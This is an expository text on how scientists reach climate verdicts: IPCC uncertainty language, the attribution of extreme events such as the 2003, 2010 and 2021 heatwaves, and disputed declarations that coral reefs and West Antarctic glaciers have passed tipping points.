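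"Low confidence" is also easy to misread, because it sounds like "probably false". In 2013 the IPCC had low confidence that humans had contributed to warming in Antarctica, because the measurements there were too uncertain. That was not evidence that the warming was natural. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell IPCC authors to use the term only for areas of major concern and to explain why they use it. The IPCC gave its reason for Antarctica, but a headline or a settlement rule can easily leave it out.

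The two scales are also hard to interpret together. The guidance note says to give an event's likelihood only when confidence is high or very high. Yet the 2013 summary called 1983–2012 "likely" the Northern Hemisphere's warmest 30-year period in 1,400 years, with only "medium confidence". Readers can't tell from this how far to lower the 66% minimum probability that "likely" denotes.

Critics also think the IPCC is too cautious. Herrando-Pérez et al. (2019) argue that its openness about uncertainty makes its reporting conservative. A study summarised in Climate Signals' *A probabilistic quantification of the anthropogenic component of twentieth century global warming* supports them on the 2007 verdict, because it implies that the IPCC could have given the same grade to a much stronger claim. The study found a probability above 90% that greenhouse gases alone would have caused more warming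 than was observed from 1950 to 2005, because aerosols had offset part of the greenhouse warming.

The steady rise in the grades is weaker evidence of caution than it may seem, because even a perfectly judged probability for a true claim tends to rise as evidence accumulates.

### What graded verdicts need

A graded verdict needs a standing body whose judgment people on different sides will accept. Governments set up the IPCC through two United Nations agencies in 1988, before the evidence could support any verdict on human influence. Governments approve the summaries of its reports line by line, which slows the work and gives reluctant governments a chance to weaken the wording, but makes the result harder for them to reject later.

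The body also has to repeat its assessments, preferably grading the same claim each time. Someone who bet in 2008 that the next report would upgrade the 2007 verdict to "extremely likely" would have faced a dispute in 2013, because that year's report gave the grade to a different claim. The wait between verdicts can also be long, as with the eight years before the next one. A verdict's date shows only when the panel agreed on it, so the 2001 verdict doesn't mean that human influence became the main cause of warming that year.

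Finally, the experts need a shared method for weighing evidence. The IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2017) reports that an outside review in 2010 made six recommendations on how the IPCC handled evidence and uncertainty, including a common scale for all its working groups. A common scale makes judgments comparable, but the evidence for attribution came from physics that predicted a different pattern for each cause. If greenhouse gases and the sun had warmed the atmosphere in the same pattern, the regression could not have separated their effects, even if "likely" had been carefully defined.

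## Attributing single extreme events to climate change

The IPCC's conclusions about human influence cover warming over decades, but people who have just lived through a heatwave or flood usually want to know whether climate change caused it. As late as 2007, the IPCC wrote that nobody could attribute an individual event to outside influences, although a change in its probability might be attributable. Scientists now routinely estimate that change, sometimes within weeks of the event.

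### From cause to odds

In *Liability for climate change*, Allen (2003) asked whether it would ever be possible to sue anyone for damaging the climate. In a later lecture, *Attribution of individual weather events to external drivers of climate change*, he gave the flooding of south Oxford in January 2003 as his motivation. A court would want to know whether emissions had caused the flood. Allen proposed asking instead how much emissions had changed the probability of such a flood, a question scientists had some hope of answering.

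Similarly, doctors can't tell whether smoking caused a particular patient's lung cancer, because non-smokers get the disease too, but they can compare large numbers of smokers and non-smokers. Climate scientists have only one Earth, so they have to simulate the comparison group, as Allen explained in a New Scientist article that Resilience reposted.

Stott, Stone and Allen (2004) applied the idea to the deadly summer of 2003 in *Human Contribution to the European Heatwave of 2003*. Inkstain's *European Heat Wave* (2004) quotes them as calling the question of whether climate change caused the heatwave "ill-posed", because almost any such event might have happened by chance in an unchanged climate.

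"Human contribution to the European heatwave of 2003" examined the average temperature of the whole summer over a large part of continental Europe and the Mediterranean. It set a threshold of 1.6°C above the 1961–1990 average, which only the summer of 2003 had exceeded since the record began in 1851. Using fingerprinting, it found that human influence had probably warmed the region's summers and that natural causes alone did not fit the observations. It then used a climate model to estimate how often summers in the 1990s would exceed the threshold with and without human influence.

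The best estimate was that human influence had made such a summer four times as likely. The Encyclopedia of the Environment's *Attribution of singular weather events to climate change* gives a range of 2 to 10 times. Stott and colleagues used the low end in their summary, writing that human influence had "very likely" at least doubled the risk.

The IPCC pointed out that this calculation assumed summers had become warmer without becoming more variable. There was some evidence of a small increase in variability, which would also produce more extreme summers. The result applies only to whole summers over a huge area. A week of heat in one city would need a more detailed model.

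### The risk ratio and the fraction of attributable risk

Let *p*₁ be the probability of an event at least this extreme in the actual world, and *p*₀ its probability in the counterfactual world without human influence. Researchers summarise the difference in two ways:

risk ratio = *p*₁ / *p*₀

fraction of attributable risk = 1 − *p*₀ / *p*₁

Suppose a heatwave has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring each year without human influence on the climate and a 1 in 100 chance with it. The risk ratio is 10 and the fraction of attributable risk is 0.9. In 10,000 years of today's climate there would be about 100 such heatwaves, compared with about 10 without human influence, so about 90 of the 100 are extra.

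The probabilities *p*₀ and *p*₁ don't determine how likely it is that climate change caused a particular heatwave, because they show how often heatwaves occur in each world but not whether the same ones would occur in both. If warming added 90 heatwaves and left the other ten unchanged, a heatwave picked at random would have a 90% chance of being one of the extra ones. But weather is chaotic, and a world without emissions would have had different weather in any given summer. If the weather in the two worlds were completely unrelated, the counterfactual world would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a similar heatwave in the same year, so the probability that the heatwave would not have happened without climate change would be 99.9%.

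"Caused" can also mean that warming was enough to produce the heatwave. It wasn't, because even with warming such a heatwave has only a 1 in 100 chance each year and needs the right weather pattern.

### The World Weather Attribution protocol

World Weather Attribution (WWA) is an international group of scientists who study extreme events soon after they happen. It started in Paris in 2015, during a heatwave. The group works quickly because public interest fades within weeks or months, according to its *Pathways and Pitfalls in extreme event attribution*. Philip, Kew and colleagues (2020), in *A protocol for probabilistic extreme event attribution analyses*, divide the group's method into eight steps, from choosing an event to publishing the result. They prefer the term "probability ratio" to "risk ratio", because in disaster research "risk" also covers how many people an event can harm.

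World Weather Attribution (WWA) tries to choose events by how much harm they did, regardless of the result its scientists expect. Even so, a collection of such studies will contain too many events that warming has made worse, because events that have become rarer seldom come up for study.

The researchers then define the event as a single number above or below a threshold, such as the highest three-day average rainfall at a station on the US Gulf Coast. They choose a variable, an area, a duration and a season, preferably to match the harm. For outdoor workers in India, the afternoon temperature may be the right measure. In Europe, where many people at risk are elderly and indoors, a three-day average temperature may be better. Averaging over a larger area smooths out local weather and so tends to raise the risk ratio.

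The next step is to estimate both probabilities from measurements. Simple counting rarely works, because a 1-in-100-year event may appear in the record once or not at all. Instead, the researchers fit a curve that gives the probability of extremes of every size. For heat, they assume that the curve keeps its shape and moves up as the world warms:

*μ* = *μ*₀ + *αT*

Here *μ* is the position of the curve, *T* is global temperature, smoothed over four years to reduce the effect of El Niño, and *α* is how much local extremes warm for each degree of global warming. Today's *T* gives *p*₁, and the value for about 1900 gives *p*₀. The researchers repeat the fit about a thousand times on random resamples of the data to get a 95% range.

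In 2018, the Dutch town of De Bilt broke its record for the warmest day by 1.6°C. The fitted curve for 1900 had an upper limit far below the new record, so *p*₀, the estimated probability of such a day in 1900, was zero and the risk ratio was infinite. Because the upper limit depended on their assumptions, Philip and colleagues preferred to say that such a day would have been extremely unlikely around 1900.

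Measurements can show a trend but not its cause, so the researchers also need climate models. They keep only models that are detailed enough to simulate the event and produce extremes with about the same spread as the real ones. A model should also produce them for the right physical reasons, which is harder to check. If fewer than two models pass, WWA doesn't consider the result robust.

Finally, the researchers combine the results from observations and models. If natural variability can explain the differences between the results, the researchers take a weighted average. If it can't, they widen the uncertainty range. If the observed and simulated trends are incompatible, they make no attribution statement.

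Attribution scientists also look at changes in how many people an event can harm. In a study of water shortages in São Paulo, WWA scientists found no trend in rainfall, but the city had many more people and each used more water.

Philip and colleagues give an example of each possible outcome:

| Event | Risk ratio (95% range) | Effect of climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme rain in Louisiana, 2016 | 2.8 (1.7 to 3.8) | More likely |
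| Cold wave in Peru, 2013 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.21) | Less likely |
| Drought in Ethiopia, 2015 | 0.3 to 5 | No change found |
| Mediterranean heatwave, 2017 | None given | Unable to say |

Philip and colleagues use the Ethiopian drought as an example of an event whose frequency climate change did not alter. That claim is too strong, because the uncertainty range includes both a large decrease and a fivefold increase in frequency. They were stricter about the Mediterranean heatwave. Measurements suggested that such heat had become at least five times as likely since 1950, but the researchers made no formal attribution because the models overestimated its natural variability.

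The Peruvian cold wave also shows a weakness of the fraction of attributable risk. With a ratio of 0.08, the formula gives −11.5, which can't be interpreted as a fraction of the risk.

### The 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest

*Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors* (Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues, 2025) applies a version of the WWA method to more than 200 heatwaves. Its main example is the 2021 heatwave in the north-western United States, which EM-DAT, an international disaster database, lists as lasting from 26 to 30 June and affecting Oregon, Washington, Idaho, northern California and western Nevada. The researchers averaged the temperature over exactly those places and days, including the nights, because people suffer more when they can't cool down after dark.

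They calculated the same average for every year since 1950 and fitted a curve that shifts with global temperature, using ERA5 and Berkeley Earth's data. They did the same with up to ten climate models, chosen because their seasons matched the region's and their extremes had a realistic spread. The observations and the models each counted for half of the final estimate.

ERA5 alone gave an estimate that climate change had made the heatwave 4.4°C hotter than it would have been in 1850–1900 (95% range 2.2 to 6.8°C). Adding the other data lowered the estimate to 3.1°C (1.4 to 5.1°C). The central estimate of the risk ratio was above 10,000, but the low end of the range was 7.

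Both ends of that enormous range lead to the same conclusion, since a ratio of 7 gives an attributable fraction of 0.86 and a ratio of 10,000 gives 0.9999. Quilcaille and colleagues cite an earlier study by Philip and others that found a ratio of at least 150 but a smaller increase in temperature, 2.0°C. They attribute the differences to how each team defined the heatwave and to its rarity. When an event is far beyond the record, there are no similar events against which to check the curve's shape.

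### The Russian heatwave and the choice of question

The risk ratio depends on the threshold even when the amount of warming is the same. Suppose a region's summer temperatures follow a bell curve, and warming has moved the curve up by 0.76 standard deviations (a measure of the usual spread between years). This is the shift that turns a 1-in-1,000 event into a 1-in-100 event:

| Threshold, in standard deviations above the old average | *p*₀ | *p*₁ | Risk ratio |
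|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 9 | 5 |
| 3.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 |
| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 1,650 | 19 |

A researcher can therefore get a larger ratio just by defining the event as more extreme. The choice between measuring the event's probability and its size matters even more, as two studies of the 2010 heatwave in western Russia showed. July there was more than 5°C warmer than average, and 55,000 people died.

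Dole, Hoerling and colleagues concluded in *Was there a basis for anticipating the 2010 Russian heat wave?* (2011) that the heat wave was "mainly due to natural internal atmospheric variability". A long-lived high-pressure system had settled over the region, as in earlier heat waves there. Later that year, Stefan Rahmstorf and Dim Coumou estimated an 80% probability that the July heat record would not have happened without recent warming, and wrote that their results contradicted Dole's.

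Otto, Massey and colleagues (2012), in *Reconciling two approaches to attribution of the 2010 Russian heat wave*, argued that both could be right. They simulated the 1960s about 1,600 times and the 2000s about 1,200 times. In these simulations, a heatwave as large as the one in 2010 came once every 99 years in the 1960s climate and once every 33 years in the 2000s climate. The risk ratio was therefore 3, and warming accounted for two-thirds of the present risk. But warming had made a 33-year heatwave only about 1°C hotter, a fifth of the 5°C departure from average, so the heatwave's size was mostly natural, as Dole had concluded.

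Otto and colleagues also reworded Rahmstorf and Coumou's result to say that the probability of a record had risen fivefold, so 80% of the current risk came from the warming trend. Rahmstorf and Coumou had presented this 80%, the attributable fraction, as the probability that the record would not have happened without the warming trend.

The argument is convincing, but Otto and colleagues called their numbers illustrative. Their model was 3°C too hot in the region, and the result depends on how they corrected it. The two earlier teams also disagreed about whether the region had warmed at all. Dole's team found no significant trend in July temperatures since 1880. In University of Colorado Boulder's *Natural variability main culprit of deadly Russian heat wave, study finds* (2011), Dole compared looking for a trend to listening for a quiet conversation under a noisy fan. Otto and colleagues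 did find a trend, using only the more reliable data since 1950 and comparing them with global temperature. Without that trend, the measurements would have shown no change in probability to reconcile with Dole's result.

### Storylines and the two kinds of error

Risk ratios work best for heat. Storms and floods depend more on winds, and climate models are much less reliable at predicting how warming changes winds. In 2015, Kevin Trenberth, John Fasullo and Theodore Shepherd proposed taking the weather pattern as given and asking how warming had affected its impact. Shepherd developed this into the storyline approach. For a hurricane, it means asking how much more rain fell because the sea was warmer and the air held more moisture. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming, so researchers can estimate this roughly even if nobody knows whether hurricanes are becoming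 more common.

The drawback is that warming can make one storm wetter without making heavy rain more likely. If warming made a certain kind of storm 7% wetter but half as common, researchers using the storyline approach would attribute the extra rain in each storm to warming, even though a town in the storms' path might flood less often than before.

Many attribution scientists reacted angrily to the proposal, and some called it a lowering of standards. Elisabeth Lloyd, a philosopher of science, and Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science, argued in 2018 that the dispute was partly about which error is worse. The usual methods guard against wrongly blaming climate change but sometimes miss a real effect. A storyline is less likely to miss an effect but more likely to overstate one. Lloyd and Oreskes thought neither approach was inherently right, because which error is worse depends on the situation.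 An engineer designing a flood wall would worry more about an underestimate, while a company facing a claim for damages would worry more about an overestimate.

Philip and colleagues accept that the approaches are complementary, but WWA uses risk ratios because planners need numbers and storylines are hard to standardise. Philip and colleagues also raise a technical objection to fixing the weather pattern. The pattern behind a record event was close to ideal for producing it, so almost any change to the simulation, including cooling, can weaken the event. A comparison with a cooler past could then exaggerate the effect of warming. They suggest simulating a warmer world as well. If the event is weaker there too, the fixed pattern has probably distorted the result.

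The protocol also guards against missing real effects. WWA doesn't treat the lack of a significant trend in the measurements as proof that climate change had no effect. Philip and colleagues advise against publishing only the low end of a range, partly because news reports usually drop the words "at least". Someone who read that human influence had doubled the risk of a summer like 2003's would not learn that the best estimate was a fourfold increase.

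### Linking heatwaves to individual companies

Researchers have also tried to divide the change in probability among those who produced the emissions. *Assigning historical responsibilities for extreme weather events* (2017) did this for countries, and Quilcaille and colleagues did it for the 180 largest producers of fossil fuels and cement. These "carbon majors" include private companies, state-owned companies and whole national industries. Each producer's total includes the emissions from customers burning its fuel. Including them is a choice about responsibility that climate science can't show to be right or wrong.

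Quilcaille and colleagues ran a simple climate model with all emissions, then reran it leaving out one producer's carbon dioxide and methane at a time. The difference in global temperature was that producer's contribution to warming. Together, the 180 producers accounted for 0.67°C of the 1.30°C of warming by 2023, and the 14 largest accounted for half of that 0.67°C.

Dividing a heatwave's probability among emitters is harder, because each additional bit of warming raises the probability by more than the last. Suppose two equal emitters caused all the warming, and a heatwave's yearly probability is 1 in 1,000 with neither, 3 in 1,000 with one and 10 in 1,000 with both. Removing one emitter from today's world lowers the probability by 7 in 1,000, but adding one to the pre-industrial world raises it by only 2 in 1,000. Quilcaille and colleagues average the two results, which here gives each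 emitter 4.5 in 1,000. These shares add up to the total increase of 9 in 1,000. With 180 producers, the shares add up only approximately, so the researchers checked the sum for every heatwave and dropped one heatwave that failed.

They started with 226 reported heatwaves from 2000 to 2023 and kept 213 after this and other tests. Climate change had made all 213 more likely, by a median factor of about 20 in the 2000s and 200 in the 2010s. The carbon majors accounted for about half the increase in the heatwaves' intensity.

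Emissions from Elgaugol, the smallest of the 180 producers, were enough on their own to make 16 heatwaves at least 10,000 times as likely as in the pre-industrial climate. The multiplier is so large because the pre-industrial probabilities were close to zero. If a heatwave had a pre-industrial probability of one in a billion and a company's emissions added 1 in 100,000, they would have multiplied the probability by about 10,000. But if the heatwave's probability today is 1 in 100, the company accounts for only a thousandth of it. Many companies can each have a multiplier of 10,000 for the same heatwave, so a company's share of today's probability is a better guide to its responsibility.

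Scientific American reported that many of the estimates for single companies are also very uncertain, largely because the most extreme heatwaves are rare. The selection is geographically uneven too, since only nine of the 226 heatwaves were in Africa, Latin America or the Caribbean.

### Attribution in court

When the study of the 2003 summer came out, Allen told New Scientist that courts would first have to decide whether to admit such evidence, and then whom to hold responsible. In *Deploying the science of extreme weather attribution in the courts*, the lawyers Marjanac and Patton (2017) wrote that attribution science was overturning the old assumption that nobody could prove a link between emissions and extreme weather.

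In American lawsuits over toxic substances, courts have sometimes asked whether exposure at least doubled the risk of a disease, which means a risk ratio of 2 or more. At a ratio of 2, the attributable fraction is one half, and these courts treat reaching that level as showing that the exposure "more likely than not" caused the illness. Strictly, this has the same flaw as reading an attributable fraction of 0.9 as the probability that climate change caused a heatwave, but it gives courts a workable rule.

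Judges can also decide a climate case without settling how much one company contributed. In May 2025, a German appeal court in Hamm dismissed a Peruvian farmer's claim against the energy company RWE over the risk of a flood from a glacial lake. The court accepted that large emitters could in principle be liable, but found that the chance of a flood reaching the farmer's house was too small, so it did not have to rule on RWE's share of the risk.

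Quilcaille and colleagues hope their results will help in such cases, and note that the evidence in climate lawsuits often lags behind the science. But linking a company to a heatwave doesn't establish how much of the damage the company caused. Philip and colleagues report that extra deaths from high temperatures more than halved in Paris and Barcelona after the cities introduced heat plans following the 2003 heatwave. The harm from the same temperature can therefore change a lot within a few years, for reasons unrelated to emissions.

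### When to trust a risk ratio

Nobody can measure *p*₀, so a risk ratio is only as reliable as the model of the counterfactual world. Researchers can test their models against the past climate, and the models sometimes fail. In India, models showed strong warming of the hottest afternoons where measurements showed no trend. The models left out irrigation, which cools the air, and probably underestimated the cooling effect of air pollution. Philip and colleagues decided that these models were not good enough for studying trends in Indian heatwaves.

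Estimating the probability of a rare event also requires many comparable events. Philip and colleagues consider 150 years of consistent measurements ideal but rarely available. For the Louisiana rain, roughly a 1-in-500-year event, the researchers pooled data from 19 weather stations along the Gulf Coast, each with at least 80 years of measurements. Because one storm can hit several stations at once, the pooled data were equivalent to only about eight independent records.

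Researchers also have to choose the method before they see the result, because different reasonable choices can give different results. WWA leaves the event out of the curve fit, because the event prompted the study and a record temperature would exaggerate the trend. Quilcaille and colleagues include it because they don't want to discard a real observation. Researchers haven't agreed on which is better, and a team that chose after seeing the results could pick whichever method gave the ratio it preferred.

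## Declaring tipping points crossed: coral reefs and ice sheets

Global temperature can fall back below a limit, but a coral reef or an ice sheet may not recover even if temperature falls. A tipping point is a level of pressure beyond which a system's change sustains itself. In 2014, glaciologists announced that part of Antarctica had passed a point of no return, and in 2025 other scientists declared that tropical coral reefs had passed a tipping point. Both announcements came long before anyone could observe the full loss, and both were disputed by other scientists.

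### A system with two stable states

According to *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a review of statistical warning methods, theoretical models suggest that a reef can settle into either of two states, one dominated by coral and the other by algae. Healthy corals build a complex structure where young corals can establish themselves. Once algae dominate, corals have trouble coming back.

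A standard equation gives the simplest picture of such a system:

d*x*/d*t* = *x* − *x*³ − *p*

Here *x* is the condition of the reef and *p* is the pressure on it, such as heat. With no pressure, the reef is stable at *x* = 1 (coral) and at *x* = −1 (algae), and *x* = 0 is the dividing line. As the pressure rises, the coral state gets slightly worse, until at *p* = 0.385 it stops being stable and the reef starts to slide towards algae. Lowering *p* to 0.3 afterwards won't bring the coral back, because the algae state lasts until *p* drops below −0.385.

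Suppose a warmer ocean raises the pressure *p* to 0.4, past the threshold. The reef still looks much as it did, because *x* has only dropped to about 0.58 and is falling very slowly. The coral recovers if the pressure returns to zero while *x* is still positive. If *x* is already negative by then, the reef continues to the algae state, and divers may not recognise the change until years later.

Public statements often fail to distinguish between when the pressure passes the threshold, when the loss becomes unavoidable and when somebody observes it. These dates can be decades apart, or centuries for an ice sheet. Whether a loss is unavoidable also depends on what people could still do. In the equation, a reef with *x* just below zero is lost if the pressure can only return to zero, but not if it can fall below zero.

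Scientists use the word "commitment" for future change that past causes have already made unavoidable. In *Considerations for determining warm-water coral reef tipping points*, Pearce-Kelly, Altieri and colleagues (2025) estimate that the ocean takes 25 to 50 years to complete most of the warming from a given amount of greenhouse gas. They conclude that reefs can pass a threshold decades before the full damage appears. This commitment depends on the amount of greenhouse gas in the air staying the same. If emissions stopped entirely, carbon dioxide levels would begin to fall, and the IPCC, in its 2021 report, expected little further surface warming.

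### The coral declaration

The *Global Tipping Points Report*, published in October 2025, was written by 160 scientists in 23 countries. The University of Exeter led it, and the Bezos Earth Fund helped fund it. Global Tipping Points' *Case Studies* puts the tipping point of warm-water reefs at 1.2°C of warming as a central estimate, with a range of 1 to 1.5°C. Warming was about 1.4°C at the time. The scientists judged that reefs were more than 99% likely to tip even if warming stabilised at 1.5°C.

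Perry (2025), writing for the news agency AFP, called this the first time scientists had declared that the Earth had probably reached a tipping point. But Pearce-Kelly and colleagues had written in an abstract eight months earlier that the thresholds "have already been exceeded". The statement made news in October because a large report brought it to journalists' attention.

Warming had already passed 1.2°C when the previous edition of the report came out in 2023, but the scientists waited two more years to declare the tipping point crossed. In *Warm Water Coral Reef Chapter Q&A*, McField, Pearce-Kelly and Roman-Cuesta (2025) explain that in 2023 they weren't sure the world was so close to 1.5°C, the top of the range. Warming then exceeded 1.5°C in 2024, during the worst global bleaching event on record.

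Bleaching happens when corals in unusually warm water expel the algae that live inside them. Corals can survive it, but long or repeated bleaching kills many of them. The 2023–2025 bleaching event exposed more than 80% of the world's reefs to enough heat to cause bleaching. This figure doesn't measure how many corals died. The Global Coral Reef Monitoring Network's *Status of Coral Reefs of the World* (2026), compiled from 87,299 surveys, found that the area of living hard coral fell by 8.9% between 2023 and 2024. That was the largest one-year loss on record, and it doesn't include the later effects of the bleaching.

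The process was much less formal than the IPCC's. Governments did not approve the text, and no written rule specified what evidence would justify a declaration. The threshold came from expert judgment of published studies. McField, Pearce-Kelly and Roman-Cuesta, who answered questions about the declaration, were also among the scientists who endorsed the 1.2°C estimate in the earlier paper, so that paper is not an independent check.

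That paper was a perspective piece, for which the journal's editor considered a systematic literature review unnecessary. One scientist, who had read only the abstract, objected that the planet was already past the proposed thresholds and that Pearce-Kelly and colleagues had to admit it. They added text to acknowledge this, but replied that reefs and oceans respond with a delay and that it was an open question how far crossing a threshold leads to irreversible change. This is a large concession, because most readers would take "tipping point" to mean irreversible change.

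### Objections and replies

Peter Mumby, a coral scientist at the University of Queensland, accepted that reefs were declining but not that they were heading for collapse. In e-mc2.gr's *Planet’s first catastrophic climate tipping point reached, report says*, he cited emerging evidence that corals can adapt and that some reefs could remain viable at 2°C of warming. He feared that people would give up on reefs if they thought nothing could save them. The Australian Institute of Marine Science warned that global figures hide large regional differences, and said there was still a narrow opportunity to act because temperatures had not stabilised.

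Mike Barrett of the conservation group WWF-UK, who co-wrote the report, replied that reef conservation was more important than ever, especially in places where the effects of warming are weaker. McField and colleagues wrote that they were not saying "everything is now lost". In an interview with Gizmodo, McField compared reefs to a hundred people with dangerously high cholesterol, who will die at different rates.

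This analogy explains why reefs would die at different times, but it doesn't answer the objection that they may have different thresholds. If some reefs tip at 1°C and others at 2°C, a central estimate of 1.2°C describes a collection of reefs, and the world's coral would decline gradually as one reef after another tipped. David Armstrong McKay and colleagues partly allow for this in their influential 2022 review of tipping points in *Science*. They class coral reefs as a system that tips region by region, at roughly similar levels of warming, rather than as a single global unit like an ice sheet.

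How much corals will adapt is harder to settle. Pearce-Kelly and colleagues cite projections that 70 to 90% of coral will be lost at 1.5°C, with finer-scale models projecting 95 to 99%. They also accept that the usual measure of dangerous heat may need adjusting as sensitive corals die and the survivors adapt. If these changes happen quickly, models based on past bleaching will overestimate the losses.

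### What the reef surveys found

The IPCC's 2018 report, which Pearce-Kelly and colleagues quote in support of their threshold, stated with high confidence that coral-dominated reefs would be "non-existent" at 1.2°C of warming or more. In 2024, with long-term warming above that level, living hard coral still covered 25.8% of the world's reef surface, compared with an average of 30.2% for 1980–2009. Current coral cover can't show whether the damage is arriving late or the threshold is too low.

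Pearce-Kelly and colleagues count a reef as collapsed when living coral drops to around 10% and fails to recover for a decade. By that definition, a reef that lost most of its coral in 2024 can't count as collapsed until the mid-2030s. *El Niño-driven phase shift to algal dominance* describes one local change that is already visible, a shift from coral to algae on the reefs of Isla del Caño, off Costa Rica.

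GCRMN's scientists rejected the stronger reading of the 2025 declaration, writing that reefs "have not crossed a point of no return". Their best evidence is that coral cover nearly recovered from the third global bleaching event, falling by 6.6% and then rising by about 6% between 2017 and 2019. Large algae covered only 6.8% of reefs in 2024, which GCRMN doesn't regard as a sign of irreversible change.

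Changes in coral cover also vary widely by region. Cover has fallen by 43% in the Caribbean and by 49% in the sea area around the Persian Gulf, but it has risen by 43% in the western Indian Ocean, where reefs were already degraded when the comparison period began. Four of the ten regions show no clear long-term change.

Reefs are still at risk. They used to have about ten years between major disturbances and now often have five or six. GCRMN's simulations show a continual global decline if major disturbances come more than once a decade. Manuel González Rivero, the report's lead author, told Common Dreams (*As Ocean Temperatures Rise, Coral Reefs Face Closing Window for Recovery*) that many reefs hit in 2024 would probably have little more than a year before the next heatwave, because of this year's El Niño.

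In October 2026, the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) classed 96% of shallow-water reef systems as critically endangered, meaning that they could collapse within fifty years, according to The Korea Times' *Almost all coral reef ecosystems face risk of collapse in 50 years* (2026). A rough calculation shows how much would have to go wrong. If every bleaching event killed 8.9% of the remaining coral and none grew back, average cover after *n* events would be

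25.8% × 0.911ⁿ,

which reaches 10% after about ten events. At one event every five years, that would take until about 2075. Real reefs recover somewhat between events, but later events may also be worse.

These assessments conflict less than their headlines. The 2025 declaration was mainly about the pressure on reefs, GCRMN's statement was about whether the loss had become unavoidable, and the IUCN assessed the risk of a future collapse. But the declaration's supporters did not keep to one claim. Tim Lenton of Exeter, who led the report, told reporters that the tipping of reefs was "already under way", which describes the condition of the reefs rather than the pressure on them.

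### Thwaites Glacier and its neighbours

The Amundsen Sea part of West Antarctica holds enough ice to raise global sea level by about 1.2 metres. Much of this ice, including Thwaites Glacier, rests on ground below sea level that gets deeper inland. The grounding line is where the ice leaves the ground and starts to float. When warm seawater melts the ice there, the grounding line retreats inland, where the ice is thicker and flows out faster. The glacier then thins and the line retreats further.

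In 2007 the glaciologist Christian Schoof derived a formula for the flow of ice across the grounding line when the ice has no support from the sides. The flow increases roughly as the ice thickness to the power of 4.75, so it rises by about 57% if the line retreats to where the ice is 10% thicker. Snowfall inland doesn't increase to match, so the retreat can sustain itself where the bed slopes down inland. Floating ice shelves can hold back the flow, so a downward slope doesn't always lead to collapse.

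Two papers in May 2014 applied this reasoning to real glaciers. Eric Rignot and colleagues used satellite radar to measure grounding lines and found that between 1992 and 2011 they had retreated 31 kilometres at the centre of Pine Island Glacier and 14 kilometres at Thwaites. They found no major ridge further inland that would stop the retreat. Ian Joughin and colleagues simulated Thwaites with different rates of melting by the ocean and concluded that, except perhaps at the lowest rate, the early stage of collapse had begun. In the simulations, rapid collapse, defined as adding more than 1 millimetre a year to sea level, began 200 to 900 years later.

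Rignot said publicly that the glaciers had "passed the point of no return". The observations showed the ice was retreating, but calling the retreat irreversible was an inference from the shape of the ground and the theory of how glaciers flow. Joughin's title was more tentative and described collapse as "potentially under way".

Later modelling has supported the warning of long-term danger but weakened the claim that the point of no return has passed. In 2023 Emily Hill, Ronja Reese and colleagues published two studies and concluded that the region had not tipped yet. In one, they briefly applied a small disturbance to simulated glaciers with today's shape. The grounding lines returned to their original positions, which they would not have done if the retreat were already sustaining itself. In the other, they held today's climate constant for 10,000 years. Thwaites retreated irreversibly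 in every version of the model and Pine Island in some, but the irreversible phase began after 300 to 500 years at the earliest.

In the simple equation, the pressure may be past the threshold while *x* is still positive. In a 2025 study, Tim van den Akker and colleagues adjusted a model to match the present rate of ice loss. Both glaciers collapsed in all of its simulations under today's climate, after several centuries of slow retreat. Together, these studies are good evidence that present conditions would eventually destroy the glaciers if they lasted. But the pressure may be hard to reduce. Kaitlin Naughten and colleagues found in 2023 that the Amundsen Sea would probably warm about three times as fast this century as in the last, even if governments met the 1.5°C limit.

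### Threshold ranges and the date of a declaration

In 2022, Armstrong McKay and colleagues gave coral reefs and both large ice sheets a central threshold of 1.5°C, with wide ranges for the ice sheets. The Global Tipping Points team lowered the coral estimate to 1.2°C in 2023. This 0.3°C revision, equal to about eleven years of warming at the current rate, did more than recent warming to make the 2025 declaration possible.

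None of these ranges comes with a probability for each temperature. As an illustration, suppose that the probability is highest at the central estimate and falls in a straight line to zero at each end of the range. The chance that warming of 1.4°C has passed the threshold would then be:

| System | Central estimate | Range | Chance the threshold is below 1.4°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coral reefs, 2022 estimate | 1.5°C | 1.0–2.0°C | 32% |
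| Coral reefs, 2023 estimate | 1.2°C | 1.0–1.5°C | 93% |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5°C | 1.0–3.0°C | 16% |
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5°C | 0.8–3.0°C | 23% |

Lenton told Perry that he was "almost certain" reefs had crossed a tipping point. This fits the newer coral range, but under the older one, a crossing would have been unlikely. The ice-sheet ranges are too wide for such confidence, and Lenton said only that parts of Greenland and West Antarctica looked "perilously close". New models can also change these estimates. In 2023, Nils Bochow and colleagues put Greenland's threshold at 1.7 to 2.3°C, entirely above the earlier central value.

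In *Warming of +1.5 °C is too high for polar ice sheets* (2025), Chris Stokes and colleagues combined evidence from past warm periods, satellite measurements and ice-sheet models to estimate how far warming must be limited to avoid several metres of sea-level rise. They concluded that even 1.2°C was probably too much if it lasted for centuries, and suggested that a safe level was closer to 1°C or possibly lower. They called this a hypothesis that needed more work.

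It is easier to defend the claim that a safe limit has been crossed than the claim that a tipping point has, because the first doesn't require the loss to sustain itself. An ice sheet that melts steadily floods the same coastal towns as one that has tipped. But the limit depends on how much sea-level rise people will accept, which scientists can't determine by measuring ice.

### Early-warning statistics

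Some researchers have tried to detect an approaching tipping point without knowing the threshold. A system near a tipping point usually recovers more slowly from small disturbances, because the forces pulling it back are weaker. The simplest model of this is

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *a* *x*ₜ + noise,

where *x* is now the distance from the normal state and *a* is the share of a disturbance that remains after one time step. If the noise has variance *σ*², the variance of *x* settles at

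*σ*² / (1 − *a*²).

The variance is 1.3*σ*² when half of each disturbance remains (*a* = 0.5) and 5.3*σ*² when 90% remains (*a* = 0.9). Slower recovery therefore produces larger fluctuations and makes successive measurements more alike. In 2021 Niklas Boers and Martin Rypdal found these signs in a reconstruction of melting in central-western Greenland, and took them as evidence that this part of the ice sheet was close to a tipping point.

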